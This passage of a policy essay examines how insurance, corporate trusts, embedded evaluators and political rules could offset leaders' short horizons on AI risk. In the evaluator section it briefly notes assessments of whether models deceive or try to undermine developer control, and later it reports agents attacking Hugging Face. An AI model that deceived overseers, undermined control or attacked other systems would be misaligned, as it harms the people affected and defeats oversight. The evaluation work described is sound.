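With insurance priced this way, the fund would accept a risk of up to 2.7 per cent, the same as if it had to pay for all the damage itself. This would be true even if the fund planned to sell its stake before any accident, because the company has to pay the premium now. Insurance thus corrects for a short financial horizon even if no one cares about the distant future.

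Nuclear power offers a precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds their coverage. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. The law also caps the operators' liability, so they don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents. Insuring AI would be harder because insurers have few past accidents from which to estimate the odds, and one faulty model could cause damage all over the world at once. If insurers charged every laboratory the same, careful laboratories would subsidise reckless ones.

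Courts could also discourage catastrophic accidents by awarding punitive damages for smaller ones. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed this for AI accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a careless practice has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If each of eight billion lives is valued at only $1 million, the expected loss from extinction is $8 trillion a year. To make the company pay for that risk through damages for the smaller accidents, a court would have to award $160 trillion each time, more than the world produces in a year.

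No company could pay such an award. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported before Anthropic's listing that the company was expected to be worth more than $2 trillion. That would cover little more than 1 per cent of the award. Even so, a 5 per cent annual chance of losing $2 trillion costs shareholders an average of $100 billion a year, which would give them a powerful reason to give up the practice. But a laboratory facing ruin over a small accident might cover it up, or decide that it had nothing left to lose.

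### Decisions by people who don't own shares

A company can let someone else decide instead of changing what executives want. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) describes how the board was elected shortly before the listing. The Trust could elect four of the seven directors, ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and investors with preferred shares elected one more.

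The Trust formally controlled a majority of the board, but one of its four seats was vacant in October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Their agreement with the company is secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how shareholders might dissolve the Trust.

The prospectus gives the founders more power. As Mowshowitz reads it, a special class of share lets them largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. The Trust takes over only after enough founders have left. It therefore protects the company more from a future chief executive with a short horizon than from its present leaders. Because the founders are in their forties, that protection could be decades away.

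The Trust is best known for choosing directors, including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic has not announced that the Trust prevented any launch. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. Trustees who don't profit from speed may still favour it because they believe in the company or know too little about the danger.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has stronger formal powers. Under the restructuring of October 2025, it appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, the directors are supposed to consider OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' profits. But the Foundation also received about 26 per cent of the company, so the money it can give to good causes depends on OpenAI's success. Most of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's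 board, which makes it harder for one board to check the other.

OpenAI's non-profit board used this power in November 2023, before the restructuring, when it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then lost their seats. The dismissal had endangered a deal in which many employees were about to sell shares, though loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's poor explanation also mattered. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company could not function without employees who disagreed with them and had money at stake. Anthropic's new structure gives employees a formal role in overruling the Trust, so they might not need to threaten to leave.

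### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Directors can't stop a danger they don't know about. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company since October 2026, and OpenAI announced its own programme in November. Such access can expose a bad decision sooner, while the person who made it is still in charge, although it doesn't lengthen any executive's time horizon.

Anthropic began its independent evaluations with six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and 凤凰网 reports that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

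Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove certain kinds of information. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. Anthropic decides what belongs in these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was deleted.

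These terms mattered almost immediately. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants to slow the race, but removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

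OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

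OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four groups as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

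Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026) describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

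An evaluator who hopes to work at a laboratory next year has a reason to judge it leniently now. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods, which address this incentive, but friendships are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

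The last objection is the most serious, because a laboratory is most likely to end an evaluator's access when it is in a hurry. The laboratory could also keep the evaluators and use their presence to reassure the public about a launch they had no power to stop. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help fund evaluators and secure their access and independence.

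## Which political rules could correct for short horizons?

Governments can replace decision makers, change how long they serve, require them to hear from someone who represents future generations, or fix part of a decision in advance. Replacing decision makers works only if age predicts recklessness, which the evidence doesn't support. Decisions fixed in advance don't depend on the decision maker's age, but the ones American AI laboratories have accepted so far are voluntary.

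### Age limits

An age limit removes the politicians with the shortest life horizons. In June 2024 North Dakotans voted by 68,468 to 44,076 for an age limit on members of Congress, according to Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Congressional Age Limits Initiative (2024)*. The measure bars anyone who would turn 81 by the end of the year before their term ends. A senator could therefore be at most about 75 when starting a six-year term, and a representative about 79 when starting a two-year term.

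North Dakota probably can't enforce its congressional age limit. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down 23 states' congressional term limits, according to Mediaite's *Voters in This State Just Overwhelmingly Approved a Congressional Age Limit*. The court held that states cannot add to the Constitution's qualifications for Congress. Steurer notes that the justices cited the same ruling in March 2024, when they stopped states from removing Donald Trump from the ballot. If a court blocks the age limit, the measure calls for the ballot to show an old candidate's age instead.

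A lawsuit against North Dakota's age limit may not come soon. Legal scholars told Dura (*North Dakota voters just approved an age limit for congressional candidates*) that anyone who sues must show that the limit harms them. The oldest of the state's three members of Congress was 67 when it passed, so he could win another full term before reaching the limit. A national limit would almost certainly need a constitutional amendment, which requires approval by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. States have more freedom to set age limits for their own officials, and in 1991 the Supreme Court let Missouri make its judges retire at 70.

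Even a national limit would do little about AI risk. In the earlier waiting example, selfish Americans stop wanting any delay at about 74, so a limit of 81 would leave many people past that age in office. It would also have barred Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, from the term he won at 83. The limit covers only Congress, so it would not have affected Trump. If it covered presidents too, it would have removed both men, who are among the best-known figures on opposite sides of the argument.

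The broader objection to age limits is that old people are, if anything, slightly more cautious than young ones, so replacing a 75-year-old with a 40-year-old would bring in a bolder politician more often than a more careful one. Dementia and poor health might still justify an age limit, but a test of fitness for office would deal with them more fairly.

### Youth quotas and weighted votes

Youth quotas add politicians with long life horizons without removing anyone. Uganda reserves five seats in parliament for people aged 18 to 30, and Rwanda reserves two. A few members can put a subject on the agenda but rarely decide a vote. A larger quota would bring in many politicians at the start of their careers, and the young Italian mayors in the earlier study tended to raise investment just before elections.

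In the United States, a youth quota might currently add legislators who favour slower AI development, but much of young Americans' recent hostility to AI seems to come from fear for jobs. If AI created good jobs for young people, the same quota could produce a legislature that wanted to go faster.

Other proposals would shift voting power away from older people. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs examined several in *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (1998). Douglas Stewart, an American academic, suggested in 1970 that people should lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first. A milder proposal, made by the demographer Paul Demeny in 1986, would let parents cast votes for their children. In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed giving votes less weight as people age, so that the vote of someone aged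 18 to 27 would count six times as much as that of someone aged 68 or over.

No country elects its parliament in any of these ways. Members of the German parliament proposed votes for children in 2003 and 2008, and Hungary's government considered extra votes for mothers in 2011, but neither country adopted them.

Weighting votes would also have almost no effect on at least one important question about AI. In the Pew poll described earlier, 61 to 65 per cent of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly, so any weighted average must also fall in that range. A referendum on that question would have the same result even if no one over 65 could vote.

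One objection to weighting votes by age is that citizens should have an equal say. Supporters can reply that everyone is young once, so the rule treats people equally over a whole life. But that holds only for people who live their whole lives under the rule. Someone who is 75 when it begins would have a reduced vote without ever having had the extra weight given to young voters.

Weighting votes by horizon also has implications few people would accept. If votes should reflect years left to live, a 30-year-old with terminal cancer should have almost no vote, while women should have more than men, and the rich more than the poor, because they live longer. Giving children votes avoids these comparisons, but parents would cast those votes and would not have to follow the child's wishes. A parent of two who hopes AI will produce a cure might use all three votes to speed it up.

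### Longer terms, term limits and staggered appointments

Rules about time in office address the career horizon. The evidence for longer terms is fairly good, since legislators in Argentina and some American states who were assigned longer terms by lottery often worked harder. But a long term also protects a bad politician. Voters who discover in the first year that a senator ignores a serious danger have to wait up to five more years to vote the senator out.

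Term limits do the opposite, because they create more politicians who are about to leave. The environmental record of American governors suggests that the result depends on whether voters had been pushing those politicians towards caution or away from it. In a survey of American state legislators, John Carey and colleagues (2006) found that term-limited members paid less attention to their own districts and more to the state as a whole, and that their legislatures lost influence to governors. Term limits would also remove members just as they had learned how AI worked.

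Staggered appointments are a compromise that gives each president some influence over an agency but not quick control of it. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. If nobody left early, a president would choose two governors in four years and need a second term to choose a majority. An AI regulator designed the same way could resist a president who wanted an AI system launched quickly before leaving office.

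An independent regulator could also resist a president who had won an election by promising to slow AI down. Independence is easier to defend for a central bank, because the public can see whether prices are rising. A regulator that approves a model with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe will probably look competent whether or not the decision was sensible. Its members may also hope to work for an AI company after they leave, so long terms of office only postpone the problem unless such jobs are banned.

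### Who speaks for future generations?

A Welsh law passed in 2015 requires public bodies to consider long-term well-being, and a Future Generations Commissioner, who serves for seven years, checks whether they do. The commissioner can investigate and make recommendations. Public bodies must publish a reply, but they can reject the advice.

Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, opposed a planned motorway around Newport, and the Welsh first minister cancelled it in 2019 even though a planning inspector had supported it. Howe may have influenced the decision, but the first minister also said the road cost too much. A similar official could force an AI regulator to explain in public why it had accepted a risk, which would be useful even if the official couldn't block the decision.

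Finland has had a parliamentary Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament, so they face the same elections as their colleagues. Each government sends parliament a report on long-term questions, and the committee replies. This has made discussion of the distant future a regular part of Finnish politics. Evidence that the committee has changed particular laws is harder to find, partly because it seldom handles bills.

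Bodies with more power have not always lasted, and people who aren't born yet cannot vote against a government that abolishes them. In 2001, Israel created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, who could ask for time to examine a bill, but it did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary elected an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then reduced the post to a deputy's in 2012.

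Japanese researchers have asked living people to play that part in "future design" exercises, where some participants imagine that they live decades from now and argue for what they would want today's residents to do. In the town of Yahaba in 2015, groups speaking for the residents of 2060 prioritized slower and more difficult projects than groups speaking for themselves did. The town raised water charges by 6 per cent to pay for its ageing pipes. Supporters often credit future design for this, though residents had already spent years discussing the water supply.

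A laboratory experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017) gives clearer evidence. Groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable option that left more for later groups. The share choosing the sustainable option was 28 per cent when no member represented later groups and 60 per cent when one member was assigned to do so. The stakes were small, and the result may partly reflect participants doing what the experimenters seemed to want. But the method costs little, and an AI laboratory's board could try it before approving a training run.

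It is not obvious what a representative of future generations should say about AI. Under the waiting rule, selfish people have a reason to hurry because they might die before the launch. Someone who won't be born until 2100 can't die before then, so for them almost any fall in risk would justify more waiting. That could mean decades of delay while living people died of diseases AI might have cured. This is a good reason to give future generations a say in the decision but not the power to block it.

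### When a vote protects the future

A majority may be willing to protect the future even if nobody represents it. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested this with a game in *Cooperating with the future*. As Harvard University (2014) describes it, five online players shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group of five if they took 50 or less in total; otherwise, every later group got nothing.

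A fair and sustainable share was therefore 10 units, half of what each player could have taken. When players decided individually, groups almost always destroyed the resource, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. If three players take 10 and two take 20, the total is 70 instead of the sustainable 50, and the resource is destroyed even though most players took only their share.

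In another version, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median, the middle of the five votes. With the same preferences as before, the median is 10, the total is 50, and the pool survives. Groups that voted preserved the pool consistently. Voting restrained the selfish players and reassured people who would hold back only if others did.

Suppose two-thirds of the population would choose a sustainable share. In a random group of five, all five would do so only 13 per cent of the time, but a majority would do so 79 per cent of the time. Voting can therefore protect the future without making anyone more generous. Hauser and other researchers later found that voting also helped when players did not know exactly where the tipping point was, a situation closer to that of people building AI.

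The benefit disappeared when the vote did not bind every player. In the earlier example, two players who ignored the vote could take 40 units between them, so the other three would have to take no more than 3.3 each to save the pool. A national vote to slow AI has the same weakness if foreign laboratories can keep developing it.

Americans might well vote for a slower pace. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), found that 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. But the respondents did not have to give anything up, whereas Hauser's players sacrificed real earnings. Voting on a safe level of AI capability is also much harder than voting on a number between 0 and 20.

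### Deciding before the temptation arrives

People often make more patient choices about next year than about today. Suppose a chief executive values a launch at 100 and a safer launch three months later at 110, and discounts hyperbolically at 50 per cent a year. A year before the early date, the early launch is worth 66.7 to them and the safer one 67.7, so they would agree to wait. On the day itself, launching is worth 100 and waiting 97.8, so they would launch. A rule they had accepted a year earlier would hold them to their more patient choice.

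Rules to correct for short horizons can stop development when a model reaches a set threshold of danger, require a wait before the next step however confident the developer feels, or bring in outside auditors on a fixed date. Dario Amodei's proposals for legislation combine all three. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists their main points. Companies would assess risks whenever a frontier model started training or internal use, and government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Models could not pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

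The most specific proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) treats the difference as a sign of investor pressure, although Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. Safety and security staff can still use the model during those 14 days, so the rule slows capabilities work more than safety and security work.

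A wait this short should be acceptable at almost any age. Suppose it delays a launch with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe by the same number of days. The table uses Bostrom's fast rate of safety progress, 70 per cent a year, and a slow rate of 10 per cent. It shows an 80-year-old's chance of living to see the launch and surviving it:

| Wait | Risk left, fast progress | 80-year-old's chance | Risk left, slow progress | 80-year-old's chance |
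|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 14 days | 19.1% | 80.8% | 19.9% | 79.9% |
| 60 days | 16.4% | 83.0% | 19.7% | 79.7% |
| 90 days | 14.9% | 84.2% | 19.5% | 79.6% |

If safety work goes quickly, a 90-day wait helps even a selfish 80-year-old. If it goes slowly, the wait leaves them worse off by less than half a percentage point. A 40-year-old gains in both cases. An 80-year-old president and a 41-year-old founder could therefore agree on this rule even if they disagreed about a ten-year delay.

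However, repeated waits add up. If a laboratory takes four months to build each model with its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait would cut the pace from three models a year to about 1.7, while a 14-day wait would cut it only to 2.7. Amodei notes that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so a few long waits could use up that lead unless Chinese companies waited too.

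Companies would also have strong reasons to avoid the rule. If laboratories judge whether their own new models are "significantly" more capable than the last ones, they can usually find a reason to say no. Penalties would also have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from skipping a wait. If that gain were $5 billion and inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. Congress has not passed such a law, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.

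### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, officials can examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday reports that developers choose whether to take part. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government had announced no way to enforce it.

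The companies have since accepted deadlines that make their promises easier to check, including one of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor to meet the December hiring deadline, then launch a new model before the audit had found anything.

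The accord also sets no level of risk at which a company has to stop. It settles in advance that somebody will look for danger, but the company still decides how to respond, and pressure matters most in that decision. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had pushed for faster testing in the months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor with no power to delay a launch might have recorded the problem without preventing it.

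Voluntary rules can still be useful. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". Such rules give companies practice with audits before a law requires them, and breaking a public promise is embarrassing. But a company that believes a rival is about to overtake it may break its promise anyway.

### Rules that work even if age hardly matters

Age limits, youth quotas and weighted votes would lose their justification as safety measures if better research showed that age has no effect on how much AI risk leaders accept. People might still want them for other reasons. Longer terms and deferred pay inside companies would keep their justification, because a leader's career horizon can be short at 45 or long at 80.

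Representatives for future generations would still be useful, because people of every age can neglect those who come after them. Thresholds, waiting periods and audits would be useful too, because they restrict decision makers in the same way whether the temptation to hurry comes from old age, an approaching election, a need for money or fear of a rival. They would also work if age turned out to matter a great deal, so they are the safer choice while the evidence is so uncertain.

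Mandatory waits can also start sooner than age limits. A wait could apply to the next frontier model, but if Hassabis's latest forecast is right, artificial general intelligence could arrive before a constitutional amendment on age limits passes.

A rule that limits discretion shifts some of it to whoever writes the rule or can suspend it. If a president can waive a 90-day wait by declaring an emergency, the president's time horizon again affects the decision. Congress could reduce that danger by letting a board with staggered terms lengthen the wait but not shorten it, and by requiring a new law for any exception. Such a rule would be slow to correct if 90 days proved too long, and it would not bind a laboratory in another country.
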